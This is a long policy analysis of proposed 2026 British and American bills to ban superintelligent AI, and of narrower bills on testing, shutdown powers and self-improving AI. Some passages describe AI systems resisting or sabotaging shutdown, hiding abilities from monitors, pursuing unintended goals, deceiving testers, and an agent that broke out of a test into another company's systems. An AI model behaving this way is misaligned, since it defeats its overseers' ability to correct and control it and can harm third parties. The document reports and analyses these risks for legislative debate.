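Schlangen also objects that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The trait about automating AI research partly makes up for this, since it includes much of what the term means. Casar now wants a separate ban on recursive self-improvement and pointed to this bill when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, so the missing definition would matter more there.

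Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Many laws work this way. For example, keeping explosives without permission is illegal even if they never go off, and few people object to that. The comparison supports the sponsors' case only if the traits listed in the bill are dangerous enough, and a general ability to deceive people is much less obviously dangerous than the ability to help build a biological weapon.

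The sponsors could reply that they mean to cover today's most powerful models, since they want to pause advanced AI anyway and cited these abilities as reasons to act. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and has praised medical breakthroughs. But this reply fits poorly with the rest of the bill, which would have the new department license advanced systems once the pause ends. If every advanced system has at least one banned trait, the department will have nothing to license. The best way to resolve this is to assume that developers could remove the traits under the department's supervision, as the sponsors' summary suggests. It is doubtful, though, that they could remove a model's hacking ability without also making it bad at programming.

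A more general reply to the charge of overbreadth is that the law often leaves the boundary to expert or common judgement. British law defines dangerous driving as driving that falls far below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, rather than listing every way of doing it, and courts manage to apply this. Similarly, the British draft treats an improvement in precursor skills as "material" if someone with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase in what the system can do. Regulations may set tests and thresholds as evidence, though not as conclusive proof, and the burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk. Every six months the minister would have to review the reasons for thinking the precautions are adequate and go no further than necessary.

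The reply works well for hacking, because testers can give the old and new versions of a model the same tasks and compare the results. Manipulation is harder to measure, since nobody can ethically test whether a model persuades people to harm themselves. Experts may also disagree, and anyone who could face criminal charges needs to know whether a project is legal before starting it.

Under the American bill, experts could judge whether a model "greatly" accelerates research. They could help less with the capacity to deceive people, because the reported wording doesn't specify a degree of deception for them to assess. The bill provides for a board of AI experts to advise the department, but it is unclear whether the board or the department could narrow the six traits. Congress could borrow the British approach by adding a minimum level to each trait or letting the department set one. The ban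 would then exempt many ordinary chatbots but still cover systems well short of superintelligence.

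## What the bills would forbid and how they would be enforced

The British draft would make it a crime to work towards superintelligence or to get close to it through carelessness, but would not require developers to have a licence to build AI. The American bill would require developers of advanced AI to stop at once and let them resume only with permission from a new federal department. The text Sobel puts before MPs may differ from ControlAI's draft.

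### Offences in the British draft

A company can commit the main offence, in clause 7, intentionally or recklessly. It does so intentionally if it does work designed to develop superintelligence or help bring it about. This includes trying to improve a precursor skill such as hacking, and having AI do AI research with little supervision. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it hoped to cure diseases, followed a voluntary safety code or did the work as a sideline to other research. The largest AI companies publish their own safety codes, so the draft would remove a defence that many of them would otherwise try.

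A company that never meant to build superintelligence can still commit the offence recklessly. Under clause 8, a prosecutor must show that the work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to bring it about. The prosecutor must also show that the company either gave the risk too little thought or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. Substantial risk is presumed once a precursor skill has materially improved, and it is unclear whether the company could rebut that presumption.

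The Home Secretary, who would enforce the law, would also have to set precautions for developers. These would include filtering material that teaches precursor skills out of training data, and not rewarding a model for using such skills during training. If a company broke these rules and the breach was connected to the risk, that would prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

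If training a model to program better also made it better at hacking, the company would have a reasonable defence provided it had filtered the data as required and stopped to investigate. If it had skipped the filtering and kept training after seeing the results, a court could well convict it. Keeping the model in a secure building or fitting an off switch would not help its defence, because extra precautions count only if they aim to prevent superintelligence, not to manage it once it exists.

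Clause 9 makes it an offence to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligent system. A company that released such a system without realising what it was would probably not be guilty under this clause, though it might have been reckless in developing it. Clause 14 makes it a separate offence to intentionally pursue an accelerant. This is easier to prove because the prosecutor only has to show that the company was automating AI research, not that the research was likely to lead to superintelligence.

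Employees could also face prosecution. Anyone partly responsible for a company's offence is guilty of it too, unless they can show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected the offence and kept working would fail this test. The ban binds the Crown, so the armed forces and government laboratories could not build superintelligence either.

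### How the Home Office would find out

The Home Secretary would designate suppliers of computing power, giving priority to the largest. Each designated supplier would have to show the Home Secretary its customer register on request, and regularly report its total capacity and the share that went to each large customer. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of using its machines for an offence, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

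These rules cover a developer that rents its chips better than one that owns them. A company with its own data centre could be designated, because the definition of a supplier includes anyone who "controls" the resource. But the register lists people to whom the supplier makes computing power available, and a company that used all its chips itself might have nobody to list. Its returns would still show its capacity, and inspectors could visit once it was designated.

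Insiders would be the other main source of information. The Home Secretary would have six months after the bill became law to set up two schemes. One would protect whistle-blowers, with anonymous channels to the police, immunity for people who report in good faith, and criminal penalties for employers who retaliate. The other would let companies report accidents without fear of prosecution, as long as they had taken the required precautions. It would also reduce the liability of those who inform on others before coming under investigation themselves.

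Some people in the industry might well use such a channel. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), several current employees of AI companies publicly support the American ban. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, works on safety at OpenAI.

The draft has two flaws that could deter whistle-blowers. The offences take effect three months after the bill becomes law, but the protections might not exist for another three months. The immunity also covers prosecution "under this Part", meaning the part on enforcement, but the main offences are in earlier parts. Taken literally, it might not protect an engineer who helped with the banned work and then reported it, even though the scheme needs such informants.

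### Inspections, notices and emergency directions

Under clause 25, the Home Secretary could send inspectors to a designated supplier or a developer covered by the precaution rules without suspecting it of anything. Inspecting anyone else would require reasonable grounds to suspect illegal development. Inspectors could enter business premises without a warrant, copy documents and require the company to let them test its AI. They could also stop the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results. This is sensible, because a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to pass.

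The Home Secretary could issue a **suspension notice** ordering a company to stop an activity or stop using certain machines, without waiting for a trial. This requires a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice must state how long it lasts, but the draft sets no maximum. A **preservation notice** forbids the company from deleting data or altering equipment that investigators may need.

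An **emergency direction** under clause 29 is a stronger power because it can apply to a company that has obeyed every rule. To issue one, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that a precursor skill in one of the company's systems has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. The direction can restrict a model the company already sells as well as one it is training. It lasts up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it any number of times after reviewing it and giving Parliament the reasons.

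The Home Secretary must set out the evidence for an emergency direction and consider whether something less restrictive would work, but the draft provides no right of appeal against a direction or a notice. A company could ask a court for judicial review, but judges usually defer to ministers on national security. Six months is also a long time for a company whose competitors release new models every few months. An appeal might take too long when a dangerous system is already running, but that does not explain why a company could not appeal afterwards.

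### Penalties, and an example with a turnover of £20 billion

| Offence or failure | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly | Life in prison | £18 million or 10% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| Deploying or operating it | The same | The same |
| Pursuing an accelerant | The same | The same |
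| Ignoring the required precautions | A fine that the Home Secretary sets | A fine that the Home Secretary sets |
| Hiding information or defying inspectors, notices or directions | Two years in prison, a fine or both | A fine |
| Failing to keep or send in compute records | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure | The same |

A company with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £2 billion, because the maximum is 10% of turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. This company's average daily turnover is about £54.8 million, so the daily fine could reach about £2.7 million, or £1 billion over a full year.

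These fines would be much weaker against a company that had raised a lot of money but sold little. The 10% figure exceeds £18 million only when turnover is above £180 million. A laboratory with £5 billion from investors and no sales would face a maximum of £18 million and no daily fine. Such a laboratory might also be more likely than an established company to try to build superintelligence directly.

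Forfeiture would be a greater threat to such a laboratory. After a conviction, the court must confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved in the offence and order their destruction unless investigators need them. Taken literally, this would include the data centre. The laboratory's directors could also go to prison, and the court must consider how senior they were and whether they tried to reduce the risk.

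### The American pause and the department that would end it

The Sanders–Casar bill would require companies training advanced models in the United States to stop as soon as it became law. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and has no fixed end date. According to Stan, it would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The summary by Sanders and Casar uses the looser phrase "up and running". The difference could matter in court, because large government departments nearly always have vacancies and the new one might never count as fully staffed.

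A president can usually weaken a regulator by leaving its top jobs empty, but under this condition, a president who opposed the bill would keep the pause in force by doing so. AI companies would also want the department to work quickly so that the pause could end, and they might press it for weak rules.

After the pause, the company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that it would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. In between, the department would monitor the system for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of any it found. If the system was superintelligent, the department would supervise its destruction. The British draft has no similar approval process. The Home Secretary could intervene at any time, but developers would not have to submit their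 plans in advance.

Individuals who broke or tried to evade the American ban or pause could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which normally means the state permanently dissolves the company. This is much harsher than the British fine, which a company with £20 billion in sales would probably survive. But a court might hesitate to dissolve a company with tens of thousands of staff and millions of customers, and it is unclear whether the bill includes a lesser penalty for companies.

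Schlangen objects in Reason that the American penalties also cover recklessness, which in American criminal law usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. The British draft goes further, because a company that failed to think properly about the risk could also be guilty. But the American rule could catch more people in practice, because the bill bans possessing or funding a system with any one precursor trait. An investor who funded a company knowing that its model might be able to hack could be taking a serious legal risk.

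### Treaties, ministerial meetings and export controls

Both bills would also require the government to seek a ban abroad, though the British duty is more detailed. The Home Secretary would have to seek an agreement to prohibit superintelligence worldwide and restrict its precursors, with inspections and enforcement. Britain would have to host or co-host a meeting of ministers in each half of every calendar year. Parliament would receive an annual progress report, the first of which would include the government's negotiating aims.

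The Home Secretary would also have to work with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and prepare plans in case someone builds superintelligence anyway. Officials would rehearse these plans every six months.

A minister could do all this without getting a treaty, because the duty is only to try. The meetings and reports would at least let Parliament see whether the government was trying. Britain could easily hold some of the meetings during its G20 presidency in 2027.

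The American bill would make it national policy to pursue agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. This policy is vaguer than the British duty and depends heavily on the president, who runs American foreign policy. In September 2026, the week Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

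Export controls give the United States a form of pressure that Britain mostly lacks. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so Washington can make it harder for a country outside the agreement to build large data centres. The British draft says only that a treaty should let its members take measures to induce other countries to join.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a fuller plan, including the text of an example treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their treaty would hold back superintelligence until people could develop it safely, whereas the British draft has no condition for lifting its ban. They concede that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argue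 that racing to build superintelligence is more dangerous. The risk of leaks is a serious obstacle because the countries that would need the most inspection also have the most sensitive information.

### Why a ban in one country is hard to enforce

A common objection to both bills is that a country can punish only the developers it can find and reach. Casar acknowledged a version of this when he said that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. They worry partly that China would gain an advantage. He also said that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address the concern about other countries.

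**Work done abroad** is the largest gap. Under clause 38, work done wholly outside Britain is not an offence. A London company that rented chips in Norway would probably still be covered, because work counts as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain. To escape the ban, the company would have to move its researchers as well as its computing. This might not be very hard for a multinational. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company could give the banned projects to teams in California. The American bill would cover far more of the leading developers, though it is unclear whether it would apply to their work overseas.

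Sobel answers that superintelligence would threaten the country where it was built. Pinsent Masons quotes his warning of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". This gives Britain a reason to ban superintelligence whatever other countries do, but only a partial one. Sobel has also argued that such a system would endanger every country equally, and if so, a ban at home would do little to protect Britain from a system built in California. The ban would then be useful mainly as a step towards a treaty. ControlAI is trying to get similar bills introduced in other countries, which, if passed, would reduce the number of places where superintelligence could legally be built, even without a treaty.

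**Models already released** are another problem, because once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and keep a copy. In Britain, an emergency direction could stop a company from running a model that is good at hacking, but the Home Secretary would not know who else had it. Under the American ban on possession, a student with a capable model on a laptop might be breaking the law, and it is unclear whether people would get time to delete their copies. The department could supervise the destruction of the developer's own copy, but it could not recall the others, many of which would be abroad.

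**Small-scale development** is hard to detect because the British controls depend on watching large users of compute. A chip that performed 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 790 years to reach the American threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer could reach it in about nine and a half months with 1,000 chips, or in 29 days with 10,000. A thousand chips cost millions of pounds and use a lot of electricity, so such a project is hard to hide completely. But a very large supplier might not have to name the developer in its returns, which list only customers that use more than a set share of its capacity. A developer could also split the work between several suppliers. Officials could still find the project by comparing the suppliers' customer registers, if they knew what to look for.

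Improving an existing model takes far less computing. Someone could download a model and use a handful of chips to train it further on examples of successful hacking. Under the British draft that person could go to prison for life, but suppliers would have little reason to suspect them. One person is unlikely to produce superintelligence this way, so this gap in enforcement may be tolerable unless better algorithms make hardware much less important.

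A national ban could still be useful. The companies closest to superintelligence have offices, bank accounts and thousands of employees who could report them, and most of these companies would probably obey a law that threatened their directors with prison. The objection is much stronger against the claim that a ban in one country would keep that country safe.

**Ministers' discretion** could weaken the British ban even where it is easy to enforce. The Home Secretary would have to list the precursors, set precautions and seek a treaty, but could choose whether to designate suppliers, send inspectors and issue notices. A government that disliked the law but did not want to repeal it could hold its two meetings a year, designate no suppliers and carry out no inspections. The precursor rules would have no effect until the Home Secretary made regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for making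 them. The Home Secretary would also have to set the fine for ignoring the required precautions, because the draft gives no amount. Most of the regulations would take effect unless Parliament objected, so MPs might never debate them.

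## What happened to the two prohibition bills

By early December 2026, neither bill seemed to have got beyond its introduction. The British bill almost certainly missed its first chance of a debate in November. The American bill will expire on 3 January 2027, because unfinished bills lapse at the end of each Congress.

| | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Official name | Artificial Superintelligence Bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
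| Sponsors | Alex Sobel | Bernie Sanders in the Senate, Greg Casar in the House |
| Announced | July 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Introduced | 8 September 2026 | On or soon after 23 September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate |
| Official text | None found | Released on 23 September |
| Next stage | Second reading, listed for 13 November | Committee |
| Expires | When the session of Parliament ends | 3 January 2027 |

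### Sobel's speech of 8 September

ControlAI drafted its bill before the bill had a named sponsor. In *UK ASI Draft Bill*, a page online by May 2026, the group said it had written the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and that lawmakers who supported its campaign would soon introduce it. In July, Sobel announced a September bill in a PoliticsHome article, writing that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". That aim is realistic, though modest for a bill that could send people to prison for life. ControlAI published the text on 7 September, the day before Sobel was due to present the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

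According to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026), Sobel's ten-minute slot came after Treasury questions, an urgent question about the Falkland Islands, and ministerial statements on Israel and Palestine and on online safety. The main business of the day, a health bill, followed.

He based his argument on the claim that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. Pinsent Masons quotes him praising AI in general as the crucial technology of the century but treating superintelligence as different. He said it would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve and copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, and that it could seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations. He told MPs that a truly sovereign country could not allow anyone to develop such a threat and that "we need to take back control", echoing the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the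 European Union. Sobel may have chosen the phrase to appeal to MPs on the right, whose votes he would need if the bill ever came to a division.

An MP who agreed with the whole speech might still object to ControlAI's draft, because its broader definition also covers AI weapons that their owner fully controls.

The House allowed the bill to be introduced, and Stan reported that its second reading would be on 13 November. Pinsent Masons' account of the day mentions no opposing speech or vote, so probably no one opposed the introduction. This is weak evidence of support, because MPs who dislike a Ten Minute Rule bill can safely ignore it.

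### Two titles and no printed text

Parliament's calendar lists Sobel's bill under its official title, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. MLex and Pinsent Masons called it the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which was ControlAI's title for its own draft.

The draft is a separate document from the bill, whose text may not exist. An MP needs only a title and a one-sentence summary of purpose to introduce a Ten Minute Rule bill. According to Parallel Parliament, the full text of bills at this stage may never appear. For example, UK Parliament's *Assets of Community Value (Sports Facilities) Bill* (2025), the official record of another Ten Minute Rule bill, has no papers attached.

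Searches found no printed version of Sobel's bill. The best evidence that he intended to use ControlAI's text is the bill's statement of purpose. Stan quotes the bill as prohibiting "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", which matches the long title of ControlAI's draft except for one extra comma in the draft. Sobel or the clerks evidently copied the purpose from the draft, but this does not show that he adopted all of its clauses. Newspapers that describe the offences and fines in "the bill" are describing the draft.

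### The second reading on 13 November

In late October, the UK Parliament's calendar listed 28 private members' bills for Friday 13 November, and Sobel's was 12th. A Liberal Democrat bill on homes and planning was first. The Conservative MP for Christchurch had 13 bills on the list, five of them ahead of Sobel's. On these Fridays the House takes bills in order from 9.30 am to 2.30 pm, and the first one or two can easily use up the five hours.

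At 2.30 pm the clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills. Any of them can still get a second reading without debate, but a single shout of "Object" stops it. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) has the official record of one such afternoon. For each bill, somebody moves the second reading, somebody else shouts "Object", and the bill gets a new date, sometimes a week away and sometimes six months. The record attributes the shouts only to "Hon. Members", and objectors don't have to give a reason or a name. One bill blocked this way was about safety in multi-storey car parks. A bill with the same title was 25th on the list for 13 November 2026, more than 16 months later.

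The official report of 13 November could not be found, but a later calendar is good indirect evidence. Fifteen of the 28 bills, including those in sixth to tenth place, were back on UK Parliament's list for second reading on Friday 4 December, so none of them can have passed that stage in November. MPs are very unlikely to have passed over all of these and then debated Sobel's bill, which was in 12th place. More likely, somebody objected to it or Sobel did not move it. The government opposed the bill, so one whip in the chamber could have stopped it. If there was still no printed text, the bill could not have had a second reading anyway.

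Sobel's bill was not on the list for 4 December. He may have chosen a later Friday or given up on the bill, and the calendar does not show which. Twelve other bills from the November list were also missing, so the absence of Sobel's bill means little by itself. The bill can stay in the queue until the session ends, but no later date would guarantee it a debate. A debate like the one Ben Lake planned that autumn has guaranteed time but cannot produce a law.

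### The American bill, from announcement to committee

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September with a summary but no text. The press release from Sanders's office called it "forthcoming legislation". Several outlets still reported that Sanders had introduced it that day, including Gizmodo, MeriTalk and, in its headline, the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The release may have misled them, because it also quoted Sanders as saying "I am introducing legislation". Axios more carefully wrote that he "floats" a ban. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, published on the day of Sobel's speech, Perrigo (2026) expected the bill to be introduced in the coming weeks.

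Sobel's bill had been before the Commons for 15 days when the American text came out. Mistakenly dating the American bill to 3 September reverses that order and suggests that Congress acted first.

The sponsors gave that text first to the Associated Press, and Cappelletti's AP story also ran in Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). They unveiled the bill in the week of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and Roll Call reported that Sanders wanted Trump to seek joint restrictions with Xi and to have superintelligence outlawed. The bill was still unnumbered on the afternoon of 23 September and later became S. 5493 in the Senate.

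A member of the House cannot cosponsor a Senate bill, so Casar, whom the Washington Examiner called a "co-sponsor", has to introduce his own version in the House, with a separate number, committee and list of supporters. Searches found no number for a House version, no cosponsors for either version, no committee of referral and no hearing. The coverage probably omits some of these details, since a new Senate bill normally goes to a committee. There was probably no hearing, because one on a proposal this well known would have been much harder to miss.

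New bills are usually referred to a committee automatically. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) records this step for S. 4456, a bipartisan bill on AI exports, which the Senate "read twice and referred" to the banking committee on 30 April 2026. The two readings are a formality without debate. The committee's chair then decides whether to act on the bill, and need not hold a hearing or a vote, or explain why not. In the House, a majority of all members can sign a petition to force a bill out of committee, but this rarely works, and a bill with no known cosponsors is far from the 218 signatures needed.

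Senators introduced about 1,000 other bills between the AI OVERWATCH Act and the superintelligence ban, based on the Senate's sequential bill numbers. The ban was unveiled only 102 days before the end of the 119th Congress, with an election campaign in between, so even a popular bill would have struggled to pass.

Sanders and Casar can introduce the bill again when the 120th Congress meets in January, but it will need a new number and a new referral, and every supporter will have to sign on again. It may return in a different form. In an interview discussed in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

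### How often such bills become law

In Britain, the obstacle for private members' bills is a lack of time. Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament* counted 185 of them stuck in their initial stages in August 2025, a little over a year into the session. It identifies second reading as the hardest stage for them to pass, though every government bill since 1986 has passed it. By that autumn, according to Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*, one private member's bill had become law, 17 had reached the second House and 15 had passed second reading in the first.

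These figures overstate the chances of a bill like Sobel's because they include ballot bills, which get priority. They were also taken before the session ended, when some bills could still advance. Searches found no separate success rate for Ten Minute Rule bills in recent sessions, but it must be lower than the rate for ballot bills, because Ten Minute Rule bills usually need to get through without a single objection.

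A few Ten Minute Rule bills do become law. In 2018 the Conservative MP Theresa Villiers introduced one to let national museums keep their power to return art lost in the Nazi era, and it passed the next year. The bill was very short, the government supported it and almost no one opposed it. Sobel's bill has none of these advantages if its text resembles ControlAI's draft, which has at least 38 clauses.

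In the United States, 362 of the roughly 15,000 bills introduced in the Congress of 2021–23 became law, as did 274 of about 16,000 in the Congress of 2023–25, or roughly 2% each time. The true success rate is somewhat higher, because Congress often inserts the text of one bill into another, so a bill's provisions can become law even if the bill itself does not.

For the Sanders–Casar bill, though, 2% was probably far too high. That figure includes many minor laws, such as those naming post offices, and others the majority party wanted. This bill would have created a cabinet department and halted work at some of the country's most valuable companies, and its sponsors belonged to the minority party's progressive wing.

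### What the bills gained without passing

Sobel had wanted to make the government respond, and it did so before he spoke. On the afternoon of 8 September, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill but were "exploring" targeted action, which left room for narrower measures against risks to national security. This was more than the procedure required, since ministers do not have to reply to a Ten Minute Rule bill. But "exploring" action does not commit them to taking any, and they gave their answer to the press, where MPs could not question them about it. They may also have been considering such measures already because of the summer's incidents.

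The American sponsors got less from the executive, but their bill was published. Lawyers and journalists can examine its wording, as Schlangen did in Reason when he argued that it would outlaw models already in use. Such criticism is useful to a sponsor who has to reintroduce the bill anyway, and other legislators can reuse the parts that withstand it. If Sobel's bill has never been printed, Parliament's record contains only his speech, a title and a sentence of purpose. The detailed British text is on the website of ControlAI, a campaign group, which can change it at any time.

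Both bills also gave people a specific proposal to support or oppose. More than 70 MPs and peers backed Sobel's bill in the letter to Andy Burnham, three days after the speech. In the United States, the most striking endorsements came from inside the industry. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". It is unusual for employees to support a bill that could close their employers, but a handful of endorsements does not show what most of their colleagues think.

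The refusals also showed disagreement over how to respond to superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but wanted a more measured approach. He and the sponsors could all have signed a general statement about the danger of AI, so such a statement would not have revealed their disagreement.

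*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives see the ban as a top priority both for Congress and for possible Democratic presidential candidates. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. The bill was unveiled 14 weeks before it would expire, so it makes more sense as a test for those candidates than as an attempt to change the law in 2026.

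## Narrower bills: testing, shutdown powers and limits on self-improving AI

Several members of Congress who worry about losing control of AI have proposed measures short of a ban, such as federal tests, a power to switch models off, or a duty to disclose how much AI research is done by AI. Most of these bills have sponsors from both parties, unlike the Sanders–Casar bill. None is known to have got past a committee, and they will all lapse on 3 January 2027, as will the proposed ban.

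### Tests before release

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever officials asked for, including code, training data and the model's weights. Under the text published by the U.S. Senate, anyone who released a model without meeting these requirements would pay at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. The programme would start within 90 days and end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

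The bill requires developers to take part in testing, but their models don't have to pass. A company whose model deceived its testers could still release it, and officials would report the danger to the company and to Congress. The programme would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Nationalization is an unusual idea from a Republican, though the bill only asks officials to propose it.

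By June 2026 the bill was still in committee with two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Republican from Tennessee, and LegisLetter recorded no floor debate.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a newer House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let officials act on what they find. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the largest developers would have to pay licensed outside assessors to report on their models at least every six months. If the commerce secretary found in writing that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. In exchange, states could not impose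 their own new requirements for developers to disclose catastrophic risks.

### The power to shut a model down

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would apply to models whose computing would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and to companies that sell access to such a model and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model and cut off its users, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

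The secretary of homeland security could order a company to slow or shut down a model after any of four events:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

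The last of these is very broad. Read literally, it could cover a customer service program that gives away refunds to please customers, though the order must be proportionate to the incident.

The $100 million cost threshold covers roughly the same models as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in S. 2938. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach 10²⁶, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. As computing gets cheaper, the operations threshold would cover more developers, while the cost threshold would continue to cover only the biggest spenders.

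A company that received an order could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during that time. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Ignoring it could cost up to $20 million a day. ControlAI's British draft gives companies no right of appeal against its emergency directions.

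The government can already do some of this. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Lieu argues that this shows why the bill is needed, because officials had to improvise with a trade law that set no risk thresholds and gave them no option between inaction and a full shutdown. The bill would therefore limit the government's power as well as add to it, and a company might prefer its defined triggers and appeals to another improvised order.

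The bill has an important gap because it exempts incidents during structured testing and models that a company has not made available to anyone else. The sponsors say it deals with the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. The bill would probably cover that attack if the developer already sold the model, because an agent that breaks into another company's systems is no longer in a controlled environment. It probably would not cover an unreleased model that escaped in the same way. The FRONTIER Act is stronger here because it also covers internal use.

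The other gap is that an order can follow only after an incident. One of the listed incidents is a model sabotaging its own shutdown, and by then the switch may not work. Supporters of a ban would say this is the case they fear. The bill is much more useful against a weaker system that misbehaves but cannot yet stop people from turning it off.

Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Hemmadi called the bill's prospects unclear in *U.S. Congress members propose an ‘AI kill switch’* (2026). The Trump administration had been playing down talk abroad that it had such a switch, and the industry argued that a slowdown would help Chinese developers.

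Moran also sponsors a milder bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers of high-risk models to report certain dangerous activity within seven days. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he said he wanted AI to flourish, "but not without accountability and not without human oversight".

Another bill, H.R. 9914 in the House and S. 5105 in the Senate, addresses the fear that a company that holds back will lose to its rivals. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model, if they first give written notice. A Republican and a Democrat sponsor it in each chamber. Hassabis has said he would favour a pause if everyone joined, and the bill would remove one legal obstacle to such an agreement between American companies, but according to Steptoe's summary it covers the release of models and not their training.

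### A halt to new data centres

On 25 March 2026, almost six months before his bill to ban superintelligence, Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres as soon as it became law. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, is the House sponsor.

The halt would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the gains from AI with workers, and keep data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips and other hardware for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that meet all these conditions, so the export ban would at first apply to allies as well as rivals.

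The bill's findings quote Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes people out, and the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. But six of the ten opening warnings are about lost jobs, and only Hinton's gives odds of extinction. The remedy fits the economic and environmental complaints better than the risk of extinction, because companies could keep training more powerful models in their existing data centres, and better algorithms would let them do more with the same machines. A shortage of new data-centre capacity would still slow them down, perhaps considerably.

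IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* described the bill as unlikely to pass because the Trump administration was promoting the expansion of AI. The Senate bill went to the commerce committee. In August, Steptoe still listed both versions only as introduced.

### Measuring self-improvement or forbidding it

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, H.R. 10180, would measure recursive self-improvement without limiting it. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it on 31 August 2026. The bill concerns the voluntary agreements under which companies let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test models before release.

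The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would let NIST sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped build the model, which could include an estimate of how much of that work no person had reviewed. NIST would also have to test whether the model could do AI research by itself.

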